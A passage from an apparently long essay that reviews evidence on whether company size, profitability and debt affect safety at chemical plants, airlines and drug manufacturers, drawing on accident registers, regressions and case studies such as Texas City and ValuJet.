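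To compare plants that hold different chemicals, the researchers calculated each plant's "total hazard":

total hazard = Σ log₂(Qᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the largest quantity of chemical i that the plant keeps on site, and Tᵢ is the threshold for that chemical, which is lower for more dangerous chemicals. The threshold is 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for pure ammonia. A plant with 20,000 pounds of chlorine has 8 times the threshold, which gives 3 points because 2³ = 8. If it also has 40,000 pounds of ammonia, which is 4 times the threshold, it gets another 2 points, for a total hazard of 5. Doubling the amount of either chemical adds one point.

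Because of the logarithm, total hazard depends more on how many chemicals a plant holds than on how much of each. A plant with 1,000 times the threshold quantity of chlorine scores about 10, the same as a plant with ten chemicals at twice their thresholds, even though the first plant could have a far worse accident.

The register is also incomplete. EPA had expected more than 66,000 plants to file. Congress then exempted fuel that plants burn themselves or store for retail sale, which removed about half of those plants. Many others cut their stocks below the threshold, and some may have ignored the rule. Kleindorfer and colleagues suspect that the plants that cut their stocks included an unusually large number whose managers did not want to spend more on process safety. A plant just above the threshold can get below it much more easily than one holding hundreds of times that amount, so the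 register may be missing some of the more careless small plants.

### Larger plants have more accidents

The chance of at least one accident in five years was under 3% at plants with fewer than ten employees and close to 30% at plants with about 1,000. Above that size it levelled off. The chances of a worker injury and of property damage followed similar patterns.

Larger plants also tend to hold more dangerous chemicals. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) report in *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data* that plants meeting the criteria of a federal injury survey, mainly having 40 or more employees in certain industries, had an average total hazard of about 20, compared with 12 for the rest. Total hazard is a strong predictor of accidents. The five-year chance of an accident was under 4% at plants with a total hazard below 5, and about 40% at those between 50 and 150.

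One regression in the 2007 report separates size from hazard and adjusts for the surrounding county's population, income and racial make-up. Each extra 1,000 employees was associated with a 68% higher risk of an accident, and each extra point of total hazard with a 5% higher risk. On these figures, a plant with 1,000 employees has about 1.7 times the risk of a plant with 10 employees and the same total hazard. In the raw data, the difference is about tenfold. The adjusted gap may be larger than this estimate, because the regression assumes that every extra employee raises the risk by the same percentage, whereas in the raw data risk rises steeply among small plants and then flattens.

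With size and hazard held constant, plants in counties where more than 20% of residents were African American had an 85% higher risk than plants in counties where fewer than 1% were. Kleindorfer and colleagues treat pressure from the local community as one possible influence on safety, and companies may feel less of it where residents have less political power.

Regulation also differs by size. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes three tiers of rules. The middle tier, which EPA intended largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses, does not require formal procedures for managing changes to a process or for reviewing safety before start-up. The small plants in the raw comparison therefore have simpler processes and lighter rules than the large ones.

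### Accidents per plant, per worker or per ton

Kleindorfer and colleagues conclude that small plants "per se" are not the main source of accidents, contrary to what many people had supposed. But they were counting accidents per plant. Counting them per worker reverses the comparison, as this simplified example with the report's approximate figures shows:

| | 100 small plants | One large plant |
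|---|---|---|
| Employees at each plant | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an accident at each plant in five years | 3% | 30% |
| Expected number of plants with an accident | 3 | 0.3 |

The small plants have ten times as many accidents per worker. If exposure is measured by number of employees, the exposure elasticity is about 0.5. That would be a far larger safety advantage for large plants than any study of trucking finds for large firms.

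The number of workers is a good measure of exposure for falls and crushed hands, because each extra worker is one more person who can get hurt, but it is a poor measure for explosions. If a plant automates its controls and halves its workforce without changing the risk of a leak, its accident rate per worker doubles. EPA tells plants to leave contractors out of the headcount, so replacing employees with contractors also raises the rate.

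Many of the people at risk don't work at the plant. Each plant with toxic chemicals has to estimate how many people live within reach of its worst possible release. The median estimate in the first filings was 1,500 residents, while the average plant on the register had 155 employees, according to Elliott and colleagues. The estimate counts everyone in a circle around the plant, but a toxic cloud would drift in one direction, so a real release would usually reach far fewer people.

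The right denominator for an accident rate depends on the decision. A family choosing where to live should look at accidents per plant, and will want to avoid large plants. A government deciding whether an industry should have a few large plants or many small ones needs accidents per ton produced, because the country will want about the same amount of chlorine either way. The register can't be used to calculate this rate because it records only the maximum amount each plant stores, not how much it produces.

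The regression gives a rough substitute. Suppose ten small plants each store twice the threshold amount of chlorine, and one large plant stores the same total, 20 times the threshold. Total hazard is 1 at each small plant and 4.3 at the large one. At 5% per point, the large plant is 18% more likely to have an accident than each small plant, so the ten small plants together would have more than eight times as many accidents as the large one. This ignores differences in the workforce. Large plants probably have fewer accidents per ton stored, but the large plant in this example could release ten times as much chlorine at once as a small one.

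### Parent companies' sales and debt

None of this shows whether company size matters. To test that, Kleindorfer and colleagues matched 2,023 plants to 306 parent companies that had public accounts for 1994 to 2000. They compared accidents at the plants with the parent's finances in the previous year, adjusting for the average size and total hazard of each parent's plants. The analysis first appeared in Kleindorfer, Elliott and colleagues' journal article *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety*, which EPA partly funded. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Equity is the shareholders' stake in the company.

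| Difference in the parent company | Accident risk per plant | Injury risk per plant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion more in annual sales | 1.9% lower (0.4% to 3.4% lower) | 2.6% lower (0.7% to 4.5% lower) |
| Twice the ratio of debt to equity | 6.3% higher (0.7% lower to 12.8% higher) | 12.2% higher (3.5% to 21.7% higher) |
| Return on equity 1 percentage point higher | 0.8% lower (0.1% to 1.4% lower) | 1.3% lower (4.2% lower to 1.6% higher) |

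The injuries in this study were caused by chemical accidents, not everyday ones, so it is unusually direct evidence that larger companies have fewer process accidents at comparable plants. A company with $10 billion more in sales than another would have about 17% less accident risk per plant, with an interval from 4% to 29%. Moses and Savage found a similar difference, 16%, between trucking companies that differ a hundredfold in miles.

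However, the formula behind these figures is hard to believe across the whole range of company sizes. It implies that a tenfold increase in sales, from $100 million to $1 billion, would reduce accident risk by less than 2%, while going from $1 billion to $100 billion would reduce it by 85%. Average sales were $6 billion, but the largest company had sales of $169 billion, so the estimate probably depends heavily on a few giant companies. Their plants may be safer for some other reason, such as newer equipment, and the adjustment did not cover industry or plant age. Larger companies may also carry less debt, in which case some of the apparent benefit of size would come from their finances.

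Sales are also a loose measure of the size of a company's chemical operations. A food company that uses ammonia to refrigerate its warehouses might have billions in sales and only a few hazardous plants. Its sales indicate how much it has to lose from an accident, which is what the researchers wanted to measure, but not how much experience it has with chemicals.

The larger problem is that the study leaves out private companies. Its 2,023 plants are 13% of those on the register. Family businesses, farm cooperatives and city waterworks are missing because they do not publish accounts for investors, so the study compares large companies with even larger ones. Limited liability should matter most for firms that could not pay for an accident, and the sample includes few of them. The small benefit from an extra $1 billion in sales is consistent with a large safety gap between public companies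 and small private ones, or with no gap.

In the raw figures, plants owned by public companies had about 460 accidents, nearly a quarter of the register's total, though they made up only 13% of its plants. But these plants were also larger, with an average of 421 employees, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between large and small plants.

The result for debt agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that everyday injuries rise with a parent company's debt. Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute the link to risk-taking at creditors' expense, but a shortage of cash would produce the same pattern. Either way, the effect of debt can easily outweigh that of size. Based on the injury figures, a company that doubled its ratio of debt to equity would need about $4.4 billion in extra sales to offset the increase in risk, so a merger financed by borrowing may not improve safety.

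### Everyday injuries and major accidents

Companies can count everyday injuries each month, so managers often treat them as a sign of how well a plant controls its larger dangers. To test this, Elliott and colleagues matched 1,086 plants on the register to their workplace injury records for 1996 to 2000. Most were manufacturers with at least 40 employees.

Plants that had major accidents had fewer everyday injuries. At 53 plants, an accident had caused a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. These plants averaged 2.6 everyday injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, compared with 3.5 at the others.

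The type of work seems to be the reason. Poultry processors have many everyday injuries but hold few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and hold far more of these chemicals. When Elliott and colleagues adjusted for total hazard, they found no statistically significant link between everyday injuries and major accidents. Plants with more than 10 everyday injuries a year per 100 workers may have had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but this could be chance (p = 0.14). The results were similar for food processors alone and for chemical manufacturers alone.

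The data include so few major accidents that the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Its finding is still a good reason not to treat a low injury rate as evidence that a plant is unlikely to explode.

Managers also have more reason to prevent everyday injuries than major accidents, because fewer falls soon reduce a company's workers' compensation costs. Elliott and colleagues mention the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two workers at a site with an otherwise excellent safety record.

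### The Texas City explosion

The accident at BP's Texas City refinery is the best-known case of a large company misreading its injury figures. BP had about $285 billion in sales in 2004, and Texas City was its largest refinery. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board described the accident in detail in 2007.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol pumped too much flammable liquid into a tall tower. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into an old disposal system that vented into the air instead of burning the vapour in a flare, and the vapour cloud exploded. The 15 people who died were all contractors in or near temporary office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit. EPA's instructions would have excluded all of them from the refinery's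 headcount.

BP could easily have afforded a flare and a safer place for the trailers. But in 1999, after merging with Amoco, it told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. It asked for another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the equipment at Texas City was in poor repair. The investigators concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had weakened process safety.

There were other warnings. Twenty-three workers had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years. In late 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned a survey by consultants, who found that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. In 1992, when Amoco owned the refinery, the workplace safety regulator OSHA cited a similar vent there as unsafe, but withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. People at the site and in government knew about some of the dangers, but head office still did not spend enough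 on fixing them.

BP was not judgment-proof. It set aside about $1.6 billion to compensate victims, far more than OSHA's initial fine of $21 million. A company that would have to pay this much after an explosion has a strong financial reason to prevent one, but only if its managers realise that one is likely.

The Texas City explosion also reversed the apparent trend in the industry's deaths. Kleindorfer and colleagues counted 1,896 accidents in the first round of filings and 1,214 in the second, in 2004 and 2005, while worker deaths rose from 32 to 44. Without the explosion, deaths would have fallen to 29, and the industry would have seemed to be getting safer on both measures.

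### Newer figures and changes to the rules

The analysis of parent companies used only the first filings, so it describes the industry in the late 1990s. More recent figures from the register are mostly totals. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a page by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigns for stricter rules, reports more than 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths since 2004. That is probably fewer than 200 accidents a year, compared with about 380 a year in the first filings. However, the two counts may use different definitions, and fewer plants now file. The totals do not show whether large plants or large companies improved more than small ones.

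EPA has changed the rules repeatedly. It tightened them in 2017, removed most of the new accident-prevention requirements in 2019, and restored many in a stronger form in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to weaken the rules again. The proposal would drop or reduce requirements for independent audits, for employee involvement in safety decisions, and for certain plants to study safer technologies and in some cases adopt them. It was still a proposal in autumn 2026, according to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda.

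EPA argues that no specific data show that the requirements it wants to remove have reduced accidents. But accident records could hardly show yet whether the requirements work, because most of the 2024 requirements were not due to apply until May 2027. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives May 2028 as the deadline for including the changes in the plans that companies file.

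EPA expects the proposal to save plants about $235 million to $242 million a year, mostly because they would no longer have to adopt safer technologies. Small private businesses would save about $197 million over ten years, roughly a tenth of the total. Larger companies and public bodies would therefore do most of the spending that the 2024 rule requires. When large companies spend more on process safety than small ones, legal requirements may be part of the reason.

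## Airline accidents, profits and size

It is easier to test whether money makes a company safer with airlines than with chemical plants. In studies that compare plants with different owners, the effect of money is hard to separate from the effect of good managers, who may make some companies both richer and safer. For airlines, American records follow the same companies for decades, even privately owned ones have to disclose their financial results, and federal investigators log every accident.

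With fixed effects, a researcher compares each airline's good years with its own bad years. Suppose a well-run airline usually has an operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) of 8% and 2 accidents per million flights, while a badly run one has a margin of 2% and 4 accidents per million flights. Comparing only these averages would suggest that profit prevents accidents. If the well-run airline's margin falls to 2% and it still has 2 accidents per million flights, lasting differences in management probably explain the gap between the two airlines better than money does.

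### Thirty-five airlines over thirty years

Rose made both kinds of comparison for 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The data consist of 726 carrier-years, each covering one airline in one year. They include about 980 accidents, of which about 120 were fatal. Like Moses and Savage in their study of trucking, Rose used Poisson regression:

expected accidents = flights × e^(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

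The other factors include average flight length, the airline's past experience, its share of international flights, and the year. Adjusting for the year matters because flying became much safer over the period. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits.

Without fixed effects, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level. With fixed effects, the estimated link became stronger and more precise. The link should have weakened if it came from lasting differences in management. Fixed effects do not control for a new manager improving both profits and safety, but Rose's result is still good evidence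 that an airline's finances themselves affect its safety.

The evidence on size is much weaker. Rose compared small and large airlines with medium-sized ones and found no clear difference in accidents per flight. For airlines that just broke even, the estimates imply 6% more accidents per flight at small airlines than at medium-sized ones (coefficient 0.062, standard error 0.183) and 12% more at large ones (coefficient 0.113, standard error 0.134). But the 95% confidence intervals run from 26% fewer to 52% more for small airlines and from 14% fewer to 46% more for large ones. Rose could easily have missed a safety advantage as big as the 16% that Moses and Savage found for large trucking firms.

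Rose assigned each airline to one size class for the whole period, so fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between airlines, would also remove the effect of size. The comparison by size is therefore as open to confounders as any other comparison between companies. Rose also left out commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, so even the "small" airlines were fairly large companies.

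### Why profits matter more at smaller airlines

Size did seem to affect how closely safety followed profits. The table shows the change in accidents and reported incidents after a year in which an airline's margin was 5 percentage points higher. I calculated the figures from Rose's fixed-effects results, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets. An incident is a hazardous event, such as a near collision, that does not kill or seriously injure anyone or badly damage the aircraft.

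| Average flights a year | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 (15 airlines) | 13% fewer (5% to 21% fewer) | 19% fewer (15% to 22% fewer) |
| 75,000 to 225,000 (14 airlines) | 9% fewer (3% to 14% fewer) | 13% fewer (11% to 14% fewer) |
| Over 225,000 (6 airlines) | 3% fewer (9% fewer to 2% more) | 4% more (2% to 5% more) |

For accidents, the coefficient on profits was −2.78 at small airlines (standard error 0.94), while profits had no clear effect at large ones. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and Rose could not reject the hypothesis that profits have the same effect at airlines of every size. Rose could reject it using the incident data, which covered only 26 airlines over six years, because incidents were nearly 30 times as common as accidents and so allowed a more precise comparison.

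Incident counts may be a poor measure of safety because airlines report many incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more. Rose's figures for international flights suggest how large this problem could be. These flights had about 35% more accidents than domestic ones but only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents, after adjustment for other factors. They probably had many more near misses than were reported.

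Rose argues that selective reporting probably doesn't explain the result for small and medium-sized airlines. If airlines that are short of money report fewer incidents, they will look safer than they are, which would hide a link between low profits and more incidents. At large airlines, though, the same bias could explain the strange finding that incidents rose after profitable years.

Rose suggests several reasons why profits might affect safety less at large airlines. They may find it easier to borrow or have more money in reserve. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may also watch them more closely, partly because an airline's true level of risk becomes clear sooner when it has many flights. These factors would all make safety spending steadier at large airlines, but not necessarily higher. A large airline could protect its maintenance budget in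 a recession and still have the same average accident rate as a smaller competitor.

### Later studies of profits

About three-quarters of Rose's data came from before 1978, when the federal government still controlled fares and routes. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, Savage (1999) suggests that Rose's result may reflect the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could replace older aircraft with safer jets sooner. If so, money still improved safety, but the advantage would shrink once every airline had the new jets.

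Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, studied 12 major and 18 regional airlines from 1980 to 2002. They again found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines. As in Rose's study, the link was statistically significant only for the smaller airlines, and here only at the 10% level.

Canadian data suggest the opposite. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage describes a 1997 study of 120 Canadian airlines by Dionne, Gagné and colleagues. Smaller airlines with higher operating margins had more accidents, while smaller airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer. These findings may be connected, because an airline can raise its margin by cutting maintenance. Smaller airlines with more debt were safer if their assets exceeded their debts, much as Filer and Golbe found in manufacturing. Airlines with large debts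 and negative equity were less safe, which fits the theory that owners gamble when they have little left to lose.

Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely at airlines that came very close to their financial targets. For every 10% an airline's performance was above or below its target, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. The study covered 915 accidents, from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

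Madsen thinks that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. An airline slightly below its profit target might reach it by putting off some maintenance. An airline far below its target cannot close the gap that way, and one far above has no need to. But Madsen inferred this from financial and accident records and did not observe anyone making such a decision. Airlines in serious financial trouble might instead be safer because they retire their oldest aircraft first or because regulators watch them more closely.

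If Madsen is right, higher profits make an airline safer when it is above its target and less safe when it is below, so earlier researchers could have found opposite results because they studied different airlines. This would conflict with the theory that a shortage of cash causes accidents, which predicts that airlines are least safe in their worst years. It also gives little reason to expect large airlines to be safer, since a company of any size can be close to its target.

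### New airlines after deregulation

In 1978 the United States began to deregulate airline fares and routes, and many new airlines entered the market. Critics feared that competition would force airlines to skimp on safety. Rose (1991) reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* and found that accident rates had kept falling in line with the earlier trend. The risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

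The new airlines seemed to be an exception. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, calculated that from 1979 to 1986 a passenger's risk of death per flight was twelve times as high on new airlines as on the long-established national airlines. They estimated that the new airlines' higher risk had cut the recent improvement in domestic jet safety by nearly half.

That figure depends on very few crashes. Only 3 of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths on domestic flights, and each had one fatal accident. Barnett and Higgins found the difference statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain. Three fatal accidents are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The new airlines' risk could therefore have been anywhere from about 2.5 to 35 times that of the established ones, even if the established airlines' risk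 were known exactly.

Studies that counted all accidents, most of which kill nobody, generally found that new airlines did no worse than established ones. One such study, the economist William Evans's 1989 analysis of 105 airlines, implies that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of established ones, after adjustment for other factors. Evans suggested that regulators might have been watching new airlines more closely.

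The results also depend on which airlines count as new. World Airways had two accidents in so few flights that its fatal accident rate from 1981 to 1985 was 51 per million, more than 200 times that of the established airlines. Researchers counted it as new because it had just started scheduled flights between states, but it had been flying charters for years. Another study classified Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, although each had been flying within a single state before deregulation.

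Inexperience could explain why new airlines had more fatal accidents but not more accidents overall. Rose cites a finding that new airlines had 0.60 pilot-error accidents per million flights, compared with 0.16 at the established national airlines. In Rose's own data, each additional billion miles an airline had flown was associated with about 22% fewer fatal accidents. Large airlines accumulate miles faster, so this is the closest the study comes to showing a benefit of size. But for accidents of all kinds, the effect of experience was weak, and it disappeared when Rose compared each airline with itself over time.

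A second wave of new airlines in the early 1990s had a worse record. Savage compared three groups of airlines that operated under the same federal safety rules from 1991 to 1995. The table gives rates per 100,000 flights. A pilot deviation is a pilot's breach of flight rules.

| Type of airline | Flights a year | Accidents and incidents | Pilot deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5,800,000 | 5.05 | 2.46 |
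| New jet airlines | 145,000 | 7.59 | 1.48 |
| Commuter airlines with larger aircraft | 840,000 | 2.38 | 0.19 |

The new airlines had 50% more accidents and incidents per flight than the established ones but fewer pilot deviations. The commuter airlines did best on both measures, even though they were much smaller than the established jet airlines. Being new therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than being small, although the commuter airlines may have reported fewer of their incidents.

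Few people flew on the new airlines, so the total harm was limited. Savage estimated that about 1.3 fewer people would have died each year if established airlines had operated the new airlines' flights.

### ValuJet's growth and crash

The most notorious of these new airlines was ValuJet, which grew from 2 aircraft to 52 in less than three years, according to Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*. ValuJet used contractors for major maintenance, and in May 1996 one of them, SabreTech, gave it some old oxygen generators to carry as cargo. These devices supply oxygen to passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when they operate. At least one went off in the hold and started a fire, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board.

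Aero Corner's *ValuJet Flight 592* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, identified three causes. SabreTech had not packed and labelled the generators properly. ValuJet had not supervised its contractors well enough. The FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression systems in that type of cargo hold.

Rapid growth probably made the second failure more likely, because ValuJet had to build up its supervision of contractors while adding dozens of aircraft. The head of the FAA admitted to Congress that the agency had responded too slowly to the airline's problems, and referred to its extraordinarily rapid growth. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) found that new airlines had higher accident rates on average, but that FAA policy did not require inspectors to monitor them differently. GAO's data ended in 1994, so the ValuJet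 crash did not affect this result. Miller and colleagues found that driving safety also suffered when trucking companies grew.

The third cause was unrelated to ValuJet's size or growth. The NTSB's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* (1997) describes a similar fire in 1988 on a flight by American Airlines, one of the country's largest carriers. Chemicals that the shipper had not declared as hazardous leaked and caught fire in the same type of hold. The cabin floor became hot and soft before the aircraft landed, but all 126 people on board escaped.

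The NTSB then urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in all such holds. In 1993 the FAA refused because the changes would cost more than $350 million and failed its cost-benefit test. It also argued that they would give little protection against a fire as severe as the one in 1988. In December 1996, seven months after the ValuJet crash, the main airline trade association announced that its members would install smoke detectors voluntarily. Large airlines could probably have afforded the detectors earlier, but as a group they promised to install them only after another company's crash.

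### Too few crashes to test the effect of mergers

Between 2005 and 2015, mergers left four companies with about 80% of domestic air travel in the United States. Delta bought Northwest, United merged with Continental, and American merged with US Airways. Comparing accidents before and after these mergers would be a good test of whether larger airlines are safer, but there have been too few fatal crashes.

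A crash near Buffalo in February 2009 killed 50 people. No American airline had another crash on that scale until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. Both airliners belonged to regional airlines flying under the brand of a much larger one (Continental in 2009 and American in 2025). Researchers comparing the safety of small and large airlines would first have to decide which group these accidents belong in.

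Even a big difference in safety would take a long time to detect. Suppose one group of airlines has a fatal crash every 20 million flights and another, with the same number of flights, has one every 40 million. Researchers would need about 70 crashes to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Scheduled American passenger airlines make roughly 10 million flights a year in total, so at that rate it would take about 180 years.

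A single crash can also dominate the global figures. A 2024 study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. They sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and the risk was about 1 in 80 million in each of the two safest groups. Those two groups together had 153 passenger deaths in five years, 123 of them in one crash by China Eastern, one of the world's largest airlines. Without that crash, their combined death rate would have been 80% lower.

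Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) report that differences in death risk between airlines in wealthy countries are almost never statistically significant. But they add that fatal crashes are so rare that even a very uneven split between airlines would probably not be significant. The lack of significant differences is therefore weak evidence that large and small airlines are equally safe.

### What common rules do to the differences

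Savage cites Barnett's finding that from 2000 to 2007 the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from long-industrialised countries, 1 in 2 million on those from newly industrialised countries, and 1 in 800,000 on those from other developing countries. Barnett found no significant differences within any of these groups. An airline's home country therefore predicts its safety far better than anything yet known about the company itself. Airlines in the same country share regulators, airports and air traffic control, and often fly the same types of aircraft.

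Minimum safety standards reduce the differences between airlines by forcing the worst ones to improve or stop flying. Savage argues that market forces also discourage airlines from being much safer than their rivals. Passengers can't tell which of two ordinary airlines is less likely to crash, so they won't pay more for the safer one.

A fatal crash may do an airline little financial harm. In a study of 62 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985, reviewed by Rose, the airline's share price fell by an average of about 1.3% on the next trading day. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's passengers, mostly within two months, though this estimate is imprecise. Rose points out that reputation could still matter despite this small response, because passengers who already expect an occasional crash may not change their opinion of the airline after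 one more.

The history of commuter airlines suggests that size matters more for safety where the rules are looser. For years, commuter airlines had less strict safety rules than the large jet airlines. From 1979 to 1985, they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 at the long-established national airlines. The 20 largest commuter airlines had 0.67, about half the commuter average. These larger airlines may have been better managed, but they may also have flown larger aircraft or used better-equipped airports.

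Small companies could also be as safe as large ones under the right supervision. Commuter airlines in a network run by Allegheny, a larger jet airline, matched the safety record of the jet airlines from 1970 to 1980. Rose thinks differences in routes and equipment are unlikely to be the only reason for this.

In 1978 the FAA tightened the rules on commuter airlines' pilots, training and maintenance. The airlines' passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the 1970–78 rate. Savage attributes much of the longer-term improvement to better aircraft, since the share of the commuter fleet with modern turboprop engines rose from 23% in 1978 to 72% in 1994. In 1997 the FAA extended the large airlines' rules to commuter aircraft with 10 or more seats, which accounted for more than 98% of commuter flying.

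Regulators also need enough inspectors to enforce common rules. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that it had mostly neglected routine inspections because its staff were busy approving new airlines. Accident rates did not rise in those years, but Savage suspects that this was partly luck.

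## Drug recalls, inspections and withdrawals

Customers can do even less to punish a careless drug manufacturer than a careless airline. Airline passengers can't tell which airline is less likely to crash, but they do hear about crashes. A patient who gets worse after taking a badly made drug will usually blame the illness, and so will the doctor. Governments partly make up for this by controlling drugs more tightly. In the United States, companies can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

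A drug can harm people because a factory made it badly, for example by letting bacteria into an injection, or because the drug itself is dangerous even when made well. Recalls and inspections provide evidence about manufacturing quality, which depends on how companies run their plants. The safety of the drug itself depends on how companies test it and respond to bad results, so a company could run its plants well but handle testing badly, or the reverse.

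### Competition and recalls

Companies recall a drug when they or the FDA discover a fault in batches already on sale. Class 1 recalls are for faults that could kill or seriously harm someone, Class 2 for those that could cause temporary or reversible harm, and Class 3 for minor ones such as small labelling errors.

*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) tested whether competition affects recalls. It measured competition using the FDA's list of approved drugs, which includes generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired). *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018) reports that the data covered 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014. More competition was associated with more Class 1 and Class 2 recalls but fewer Class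 3 recalls.

Ball and colleagues suggest that competition lowers prices, which leads companies to cut manufacturing costs and make serious mistakes more often. Companies have little choice about recalling a dangerous drug, but managers can often decide that a minor fault doesn't need a recall. Under pressure, they may decide this more often.

This is unusually direct evidence for the theory that weaker competition improves safety, though it concerns competition rather than company size. The published summaries give only the direction of the effects, not how large they are. Drugs with many competing versions tend to be older and may come from older plants. A sole supplier might also hesitate to recall a drug that patients can't get elsewhere, which would make markets with little competition look safer than they are.

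### Plants with the same owner

Quality varies between plants owned by the same large drug company. Medical Xpress' *Quality problems more likely in offshore drug plants, study finds* (2011) reports that Gray, Roth and Leiblein matched 30 plants in Puerto Rico with mainland American plants that had the same owners and made the same or similar drugs. Four experts on drug quality devised a way to score FDA inspection results from 1994 to 2007. The Puerto Rican plants had a higher risk of quality problems than the mainland plants. Gray described the difference as small for consumers but potentially expensive for companies.

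Gray told Fierce Pharma (*Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants*) that the owners were large American multinationals running their own established plants rather than hiring contractors. They presumably had the money and expertise to run their mainland and Puerto Rican plants equally well. Gray thinks differences in language and culture made it hard to pass on knowledge from headquarters. But the researchers reached this explanation by ruling out others, so something else about Puerto Rico could be responsible.

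The study only partly supports the theory that sites are less safe when the people in charge are far away. The distance in miles between a plant and its headquarters made no difference to quality. If Gray is right, a company could buy a nearby plant and still have quality problems if the staff didn't share its way of working.

Evidence on plant size is mixed. Macher and Nickerson, in *Improving Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Performance*, studied 42 plants belonging to 19 manufacturers. Larger plants and those with more varied production did better on some measures and worse on others. Plants generally did better when people close to the production line, rather than senior managers, decided how to handle failed batches and other problems. These are correlations from 27 analyses of a small group of plants, so some are probably due to chance.

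Drug plants that had changed owners were more likely to have regulatory problems, according to early findings from Macher and Nickerson reported in the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing. Takeovers may disrupt plants, but companies may also be more eager to sell plants that already have problems.

### What inspection results measure

The FDA's most severe inspection result is "official action indicated", which means a plant has serious problems and the agency may impose penalties. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed 14,162 inspections of 3,753 plants from 1990 to 2003. The result depended heavily on who did the inspection. After adjustment for plant differences, the strictest inspector was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to give the most severe result. Inspectors who had done ten inspections in the past year were 20 points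 more likely to give it than those who had done five.

Differences between inspectors make small companies hard to judge. A company with one plant may get a terrible result because its inspector was strict, while a company with 30 plants will get a mixture of strict and lenient inspectors. Small companies' results will therefore vary more even if they are just as careful. Macher and colleagues adjusted for the number of products each plant made, but did not report whether plants with more products did better or worse.

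Some direct evidence on company size comes from China. Inspectors visited 294 drug companies in Anhui province between 2017 and 2019, and 45 failed. Companies with more fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, were less likely to fail, while those that relied mainly on bank loans to meet the manufacturing rules were more likely to fail. This fits the theories about fixed costs and cash shortages. However, a company with valuable equipment may pass because the equipment is new, not because the company is large.

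Inspection results also depend on whether a plant knows the inspectors are coming. FDA has usually given plants in India weeks or months of notice, but American plants little or none. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) describes a trial of unannounced inspections in India. The odds of the most severe result were nearly 250% higher than when inspectors had given the same plants notice.

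Inspecting without notice could reverse the ranking of Indian and American plants. In May 2023, 97% of Indian plants and 92% of American ones had acceptable results, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. If 3% of Indian plants fail with notice, the 250% increase in the odds of failure found in the trial implies that about 10% would fail without it, compared with 8% of American plants. This estimate is rough because the plants in the trial may not be typical.

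### Whether buyers pay for quality

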